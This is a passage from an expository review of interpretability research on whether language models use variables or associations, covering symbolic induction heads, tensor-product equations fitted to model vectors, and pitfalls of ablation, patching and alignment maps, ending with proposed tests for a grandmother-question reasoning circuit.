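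In the ablation tests, they removed heads from Llama-3.1 70B, which has 5,120, in order of their patching scores, starting with the highest. For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, the correct answer remained likely until they had removed almost every head.

The symbolic induction heads are essentially function-vector heads, which produce a vector representing the task. Across all the heads in the model, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.86 with function-vector scores but only 0.11 with induction scores, so most symbolic induction heads are not induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt had found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, which suggests one way copying tokens could develop into predicting variables.

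Another result makes the second stage look less like inference than its name implies. The researchers used longer rules, such as AABA and ABCC, to test how symbolic induction heads select which tokens to attend to. The heads' keys and queries mostly encoded a token's position within its example (correlations of 0.73 and 0.63) rather than the variable that came before it (0.29 and 0.33). The model does represent the variable, but the heads seem to retrieve it by looking up the corresponding position in an earlier example.

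All the models outside the GPT-2 family were nearly perfect with ten examples and had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in puzzles about letter strings (if "i j k" becomes "i j l", what does "b c d" become?) and in analogies with synonyms and antonyms. The same heads tended to matter for the letter strings and the ABA task. For the verbal analogies the overlap was small or even negative, so the model uses the same strategy for different relations but not always the same heads.

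Yang and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper, in February 2025, that the model probably only approximates the three stages. In the June version, which added the decoding test, they left this question open. They suggest that traces of the tokens might explain why subject matter affects how models and people reason. Their account also assumes that the model has tied "ks" to A, perhaps with labels like Feng and Steinhardt's, but they didn't test this.

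### Varied data and plain networks

If symbol abstraction heads develop from ordinary training, something about the transformer or its data must favour them. To find out what, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA task. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, but not the other two kinds of head. Instead, the rule determined where in the final vector the transformers moved each token of the unfinished example, so that the correct token ended up in the part the output layer reads.

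Li and Webb measured how far a network relies on a general variable by averaging its vectors at the third token over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then added the difference to the vector in a new ABA prompt and recorded how often the answer changed to the one ABB requires. This flip rate depended heavily on the training data:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | near 0% |
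| 100,000 different prompts | 100% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more, 2 rules | close to 100% |

The networks with 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems correctly despite their low flip rate, so correct answers did not prove that a network used a variable. Much longer training raised their flip rate too. In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some tokens to appear in training only as A and others only as B. A placeholder is of little use when a network can predict a token's role from its identity. The flip rate fell as they restricted more tokens, from 98% with none restricted to almost zero with all of them restricted.

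The most surprising result came from a multilayer perceptron, the type of network Marcus had criticised. It has no attention heads, yet its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture. The result means that associationists can't credit attention alone with producing variables. It doesn't refute Marcus's proof, which concerns inputs that stay inactive throughout training, because these experiments drew new tokens for every prompt. It is still unclear how the perceptron implements variables. A high flip rate shows that a network represents the rule in a reusable form, but not that it has anything like Yang and colleagues' three stages.

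Networks without attention can also develop cleaner variables than transformers do. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how several types of network represent numbers. Recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next, developed variables that behaved much like the numbers in a symbolic program, except that they were graded. Transformers without enough layers had to use what the paper calls anti-Markovian solutions, which don't rely on a running state, much as a person could count a row of coins by starting again from the first coin each time instead of adding one to the last total. Grant and colleagues add that when networks match simple programs, they tend to do so in narrow tasks that are far less complex than real experience.

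### An equation in place of the vectors

When Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way for networks to represent structure, the learning methods of the time seemed too weak to discover them. In 2026, Smolensky and three colleagues tested whether today's networks had done so without being asked. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced a network's own vectors with the output of the equation

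E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler, such as a word, and rᵢ is the vector for its role. ⊗ is the outer product, and W and b turn the resulting matrix into a vector of the right size.

Their first example is a network that encodes a list of letters as a single vector and then outputs the list in reverse from that vector. The researchers choose a set of possible roles, such as each letter's distance from the two ends of the list. They then adjust the fillers, the roles, W and b until the equation's vectors are as close as possible to the network's. Finally, they replace the network's vector for a new list with the equation's and run the second half of the network. If the whole output is still correct, the equation has preserved all the information the network needed to reverse that list.

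When each letter's role was defined by its distance from both ends of the list, the equation kept at least 99.98% of the outputs correct in each of ten networks. It did poorly when roles used only the distance from the left, and failed almost completely when all letters had the same role. The researchers repeated the test with four types of network and three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving lists). The worst average was 97.3%, and all the others were above 99%. A set of 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse than the 21 roles based on position, so the success didn't come simply from having more numbers to adjust. In networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant, the equation worked well with a single role for all letters.

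McCoy and colleagues next examined seven language models, including Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-3 27B. They assumed that the vector at a full stop summarises the sentence before it, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the model's vectors or the equation's. For more complex sentences, it was more accurate with the equation's vectors. In tests on the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, it reconstructed 71% of sentences perfectly from the model's vectors and 96% from the equation's.

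The researchers take this to mean that the model has a somewhat noisy symbolic structure and that the equation removes the noise. That may be right, but the equation also starts from the exact words of the sentence, so it can restore details that the model's own vector has lost.

A test on GPT-OSS itself used no separate decoder. The model worked on six kinds of problem: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what Python code returns, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. The researchers replaced the model's vectors in every layer for the part of each prompt that varied, then let the model write the answer. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36%. The best roles, such as "second letter in the list called x", depended on the task, and the vector at each token had to include the earlier tokens as well as its own.

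### Moving a word by subtraction

The equation also predicts how to edit a thought inside the network, because a tensor product is a sum. Take the matrix for "Ann sees Bob" from the earlier example, with rows (3.0, −1.0) and (2.0, 1.0). To replace Ann with Dot, whose vector is (2, 5), subtract the matrix for Ann as seer and add the one for Dot as seer:

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
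| "Ann sees Bob" | 3.0, −1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| Minus Ann as seer | −0.6, −0.8 | −1.2, −1.6 |
| Plus Dot as seer | 1.2, 1.6 | 3.0, 4.0 |
| "Dot sees Bob" | 3.6, −0.2 | 3.8, 3.4 |

All four numbers have changed, but multiplying by the role of being seen still returns (3, 1), the vector for Bob. Multiplying by the role of seer now returns the vector for Dot.

McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the vectors of GPT-OSS and checked whether it answered as if the prompt had been different. In one case they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, and the answer should then go from −14 to −34. They also moved words and numbers from one role to another:

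| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change which list a Python function uses | 96% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2% |

Across all 31 types of edit, the average was 90.3%. Replacing a word worked almost as well when the researchers edited only the vectors at that word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors at other tokens, so the model seems to spread information about structure across the sentence more than information about individual words. Edits based on a sentence's grammar succeeded, while edits based only on word order mostly failed.

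These results go beyond Feng and Steinhardt's because the roles affect a sentence's meaning and grammar as well as marking which items belong together. Moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists changes who is polite, and moving a relative clause can change a verb from singular to plural. Roles with these effects are much closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by structure.

A network might still store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated units, as in the feature sets that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when they fitted the equation. For instance, they fitted it without any list that had C in third place, then used it to predict the vector for such a list from lists with C in other places and other letters in third place. If the network stored each combination as a separate unit, the equation would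 arrange the missing combinations correctly only by chance, one time in six for three combinations and one time in n! for n. It did clearly better than that for nearly all the networks and for all of the six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic.

### Programs compiled into attention

McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of the vectors but not how a network produces them, and they don't suggest that any part of GPT-OSS computes a tensor product. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had started by writing the program. They designed PSL, a language for production systems, which are a classic kind of symbolic AI program made of rules that each pair a condition with an action. A rule might state that if x is the mother of y and y is a parent of z, the system should record x as z's grandmother. Their compiler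 turns PSL programs into transformers that carry them out exactly.

The researchers know what every part of a compiled transformer does, so they don't have to reverse-engineer it. PSL is also Turing universal, so such a transformer can in principle run any program. Like Pérez and colleagues' proof, this shows that attention can implement symbolic rules, but not that training leads to them. It also gives a concrete description of what trained networks might be approximating, in the terms that critics of associationism prefer.

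*Attention as Binding* makes a looser comparison, extending its analogy between keys and roles to the residual stream, where many role-filler pairs are superimposed. The comparison is a way of organising existing findings, not an experiment. The paper also sorts transformer mechanisms by how well they fit the comparison, and suggests building heads dedicated to binding. This proposal reflects some doubt about how reliable learned binding is, since there would be less reason to build binding in if training already produced it reliably.

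### One mechanism with two descriptions

Yang and colleagues regard their results as evidence against both the idea that language models are "approximate retrieval" engines and the opposing idea that a network needs innate machinery for symbols. But they also think the results vindicate the claim that abstract reasoning requires symbols of some kind.

An associationist can accept all the experimental results and describe them differently. A symbol abstraction head matches a token with an earlier copy of itself and returns a position, while a retrieval head matches one position with another and returns a token. Both operations are attention, with a query, a key and a value, and the model arrives at "ks" by chaining them. A critic can reply that the chain works for random tokens only because the heads pass along A and not "iac". Both descriptions are accurate. Locke's associations, such as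 that of salt with pepper, had no placeholders as keys, and the associationist and the critic disagree about whether a look-up that uses one still counts as an association.

McCoy and colleagues separate three positions. Eliminativists hold that successful neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can succeed only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues favour a third position, proposed by Smolensky in 1988, which they call limitivism: networks approach symbol systems as a limit but never quite reach them. As evidence, they cite the 90.3% average for their edits, since a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. But an edit can also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the equation imperfectly, which weakens this inference.

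Placeholders weaken in the middle of a list, and labels become harder to tell apart when they are close together. These imperfections are better evidence for limitivism, because they show up in the models' own behaviour. Limitivism is the intermediate position, on which associations build something that functions like variables but has limits that a program wouldn't have.

It is harder to establish whether those variables extend to anything new. McCoy and colleagues withheld combinations such as C in third place from their equation, but the network had been trained on them. They acknowledge that networks often fail on combinations that were not in their training data. In work from 2020, for example, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Later transformers handle that case well but still have trouble with new structures. McCoy and colleagues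 suggest that a network's vectors may have a systematic form only for the combinations it was trained on. In that case the network would have the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but not always the systematicity they expected to follow from it.

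## What interventions on circuits can and cannot show

Most of the evidence about look-ups and placeholders inside language models comes from ablation and patching. Associationists can cite a head whose removal breaks a chain of look-ups, and critics a patch that carries a variable from one prompt to another. Since 2023, researchers have found that such experiments can hide a component that matters or make an unused one look important. The same results can also fit several incompatible accounts.

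### Heads that fill in for one another

In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, backup heads take over when researchers disable the main name movers. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described this kind of self-repair in large language models in 2023. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites that work as a warning about false negatives, in which removing an important component hardly changes the output.

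Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of "Ann", and a later backup head adds nothing while the first head works but adds 2 when it is missing. Deleting the first head then lowers the score by only 1. If researchers hold the backup head at its normal output during the deletion, the score falls by 3. The drop of 1 measures how much the model's performance depends on the first head, while the drop of 3 measures what that head contributes in a normal run. A claim that the head performs a look-up concerns the normal run, so a small drop after deletion doesn't refute it. Researchers who attribute a small drop to this kind of self-repair still have to find the backup, for example by showing that deleting both heads does far more damage than deleting either one alone.

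Researchers also test a proposed circuit by keeping it and ablating everything else. The share of normal performance that survives is the circuit's faithfulness score. Joseph Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that these scores change with the method of ablation. Suppose a model favours "Ann" over "Eve" by 6 points, of which 4 come from the circuit and 2 from a head outside it. The outside head contributes 1 point on an average prompt and −2 on a prompt whose answer is "Eve". Setting that head's output to zero gives the circuit a score of 67% (4/6), replacing it with its average output gives 83% (5/6), and replacing it with its output from the "Eve" prompt gives 33% (2/6).

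| Replacement for the outside head's output | Points left | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 67% |
| Its average over many prompts | 5 | 83% |
| Its output on the "Eve" prompt | 2 | 33% |

A head's output can be replaced in several valid ways. Replacing it with zero removes everything the head writes, including any constant part that later layers rely on. Replacing it with its average keeps the constant part and removes what is specific to the prompt. Replacing it with the head's output on a question with a different answer adds evidence for a wrong answer. The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit used averages, while the 94% score for the logic circuit in *A Implies B* used the last method, so the second circuit isn't necessarily more complete. A score can exceed 100% if the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

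### A patch through an unused pathway

Since a variable may occupy only part of a vector, researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the model's answers in the intended way. Makelov and colleagues show that the search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. It has three hidden units. The first and third take the value of the input, and the second is always 0. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third unit does any work. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives these results:

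| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch splits this difference between the two units, adding 2 to each. The second unit then takes a value it never has in a normal run, and its weight of 2 adds 4 to the output. The output alone can't distinguish this patch from one applied to the unit that normally produces the change.

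Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, once in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit and once in the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how much of the score gap between the two names each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model now tends to prefer the wrong name.

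| What the patch replaced | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole activation slightly helped the right answer, but replacing one direction in it removed almost half the gap between the right and wrong answers. Most of that effect disappeared once the researchers took out the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. Such parts are easy to find by accident, because the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768 and so maps at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero.

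Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to the third unit of the copying network. Part of that unit's direction is also disconnected from the output, since raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without this part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the only unit that carries the input to the output fails the test. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining direction shortened, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which restores the full 5. But the mix of the first two units then gives 5 as well, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. Neither version of the test works on this network. Makelov and colleagues concede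 that the roles of its units are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges them.

Wu and colleagues regard a patch that flips 4.2% of GPT-2's answers as a failure to find anything, and point to about 85% flipped in their own work on another model. They also object to measuring how far a patch narrows the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, because lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in their original paper. They argued that several components often carry the same signal, and that patching three that each remove half the gap would together flip the answer. The two groups agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the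 feed-forward layer.

In the layer where the name's position emerges most clearly, patching the whole attention output flipped about 48% of answers. Patching any single head flipped none, and patching the two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20%. A diagram that assigns each look-up to one head may therefore be too simple even for this well-studied circuit.

The same problem affects evidence that a model stores a fact in a particular place. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to a weight matrix. An edit can therefore change a fact by activating a dormant pathway, which may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. So an associationist can't show that a feed-forward layer stored an association just by editing the layer to change "Paris" to "Rome".

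Beckmann and Queloz draw a stronger conclusion from an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the system actively exploits the feature. They may be right, but a direction that responds to a concept and can also change the output may combine one part that responds to the concept with an unrelated part that changes the output, as the mix in the copying network does. Ten times the maximum is also far outside normal operation. Better evidence would come from patching the feature with values from ordinary prompts and finding the later components that read it.

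### Several explanations for one network

Even if every patch works through a pathway that the model uses, the results may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or detecting "only the first" and "only the second" separately and combining the results.

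Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that reproduce the network's answers when the rest of the network is deleted. They found 85 that made no errors, and on average each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logic gates in 536 ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

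As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Part of the reason is surely that "exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has to fit very few cases. Language models face far more varied inputs, which should rule out more explanations. In support of this, Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate this. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because one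 extra unit is a poor reason to reject a circuit that implements a completely different algorithm.

Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on the purpose. Engineers who want to control a model may be content with any account that predicts its behaviour, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Predicting behaviour doesn't settle the dispute over reasoning, because associationists and their critics can agree on every answer a model gives and still disagree about how it gets there.

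*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) calls it a fundamental premise of the field that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. This premise is hard to test if a single network has many valid circuits, because two laboratories could then report different circuits in identical networks, or the same circuit in networks that work differently.

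### Two circuits for the grandmother question

Some rival explanations make different predictions, but only under the right intervention. Suppose a prompt describes two families, in this order: Ann is Bob's mother, Bob is Cy's father, Eve is Gus's mother, and Gus is Hal's father. The question is who Cy's grandmother is. Two circuits could answer it:

- In the associative circuit, the first head finds Cy's father and passes on the name "Bob". The second head looks for Bob's mother.
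- In the circuit with variables, the first head passes on a placeholder, "the father in the first family". The second head looks for the mother of whoever fills that place.

Both circuits answer every question of this form correctly, whatever the names and whichever family comes first. They also respond in the same way to an obvious patch. If researchers insert the first head's output from a question about Hal into the question about Cy, the associative circuit receives "Gus", the other receives "the father in the second family", and both now answer "Eve".

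The intervention that separates them replaces the first head's output with its output on a prompt that asks the same question but describes the same families in reverse order. In that prompt, Cy's father is still Bob, but Bob is now the father in the second family.

| Run | Associative circuit | Circuit with variables |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann | Ann |
| Reversed prompt | Ann | Ann |
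| Original, patched from a question about Hal | Eve | Eve |
| Original, patched from the reversed prompt | Ann | Eve |

In the last row, the associative circuit receives "Bob" and finds Ann as before. The circuit with variables receives "the father in the second family", who is Gus in the original prompt, and finds Eve. The correct answer is "Ann" in both prompts, so a switch to "Eve" can't come from copying a finished answer.

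A real model might well do some of each, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found models that combine places with names. The patch would then raise the score of "Eve" without always changing the answer. The experiment can show what the first head passes on, but not whether a lookup by placeholder counts as an association.

### Maps that can align anything

The reversed-order patch replaces a head's whole output. When a variable is spread across a layer, researchers first need a map that converts the layer's vector into separate slots, one for each variable. They swap the contents of one slot, convert the result back and run the rest of the network. If the network's answers match the algorithm's after these swaps, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. The match rate is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

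Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this conclusion is empty if the map can be as complicated as the researchers like. The idea behind the result can be put in four steps, with the grandmother rule as the algorithm:

1. Every prompt produces a different vector in the layer, so a complicated enough map can recover the whole prompt from it.
2. The map works out who x, y and z are and puts each name in its own slot.
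3. Researchers replace the contents of one slot with a name from another prompt. According to the rule, the answer should now be, say, "Dot".
4. Some vector in that layer makes the network answer "Dot". The reverse translation sends the altered slots to that vector.

The network then gives the answer that the rule requires because the map has computed it, even though the network itself may have no variables. The proof assumes that no two prompts produce the same vector and that, at each layer, every possible answer can be reached from some vector. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and that it answers correctly without intervention. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for most networks, though they can fail.

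Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such maps. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for the indirect-object task that first works out the order of the names. Flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with models that had random weights, and also aligned it with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, accuracy for another proposed algorithm stayed near 50%, or chance. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small. Training can therefore fail to find a perfect map even when one exists.

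Limiting the maps to linear ones restores much of the test's value. The linear maps in these experiments can only rotate or reflect the space of vectors. They can pick out a direction in which the network already stores a variable, but they can't compute whether two names match or apply a rule about mothers. If a swap works with such a map, the network must have done most of the computation. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became accurate only as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was almost perfect from the start.

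If researchers use only linear maps, they will miss a variable that the model stores in a curved or tangled form, and may wrongly conclude that it isn't there. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. Restricting maps to linear ones also doesn't prevent a patch from activating a dormant pathway, since the misleading patch in GPT-2 used a single direction. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complicated a map may be.

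Testing on new names is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Wu and colleagues similarly criticize Makelov and colleagues' experiments on factual recall for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction that works only for that pair may just encode "give the other answer".

The theorem weakens the evidence for placeholders less than it might seem to, because Yang and colleagues swapped the outputs of whole heads without a trained map, and McCoy and colleagues' equation uses a linear map for its roles and fillers. McCoy and colleagues had to choose the roles themselves, so their test on withheld combinations matters.

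### The difficulty of a complete account

A full description of a model would settle many of these doubts, but interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have stopped making it their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make progress on directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, along with descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

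Lindsey attributes the change not only to difficulty but also to growing demand for investigations of misbehaviour and to newer models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. The decision therefore doesn't prove that complete accounts are impossible.

Partial circuits can refute the strong associationist view, which holds that a model reasons only by look-ups, but they can't establish it. Researchers can show that a model uses a placeholder in one task by understanding only the relevant part of the model. To show that it uses nothing but look-ups, they would have to account for everything that contributes to its reasoning.

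### Tests for a reasoning circuit

A claim that a particular circuit answers the grandmother question should pass five tests:

1. Necessity. Removing the circuit should make the model fail at grandmother questions but not at unrelated ones. Researchers should repeat the test with possible backup heads held at their normal outputs, and should remove groups of heads as well as single ones.
2. Sufficiency. The circuit should still give the right answer when researchers replace the rest of the model's activity with zeros, with averages and with activity from other prompts. If it passes with only one kind of replacement, the claim should state which.
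3. New items. The circuit should work for names that played no part in finding it or in fitting any map. It should also work when a familiar name changes roles, so that Bob is sometimes the grandchild.
4. Longer chains. The account should predict what happens when the question is about a great-grandmother. If each hop needs its own layer, the model should fail at a particular length. If the circuit doubles its reach at each layer, it should fail much later.
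5. Rival explanations. Researchers should write down at least one other circuit that fits the results so far, find an intervention for which the two predict different answers, and then run it.

A third possibility is that the first head has already found the answer to the grandmother question and passes on the grandmother's name. To test this, researchers can change Bob's mother from Ann to Dot in the reversed prompt, then patch the first head's output into the original prompt as before. The model then answers "Ann" if the head passes on "Bob", "Eve" if it passes on a placeholder, and "Dot" if it passes on a finished answer.
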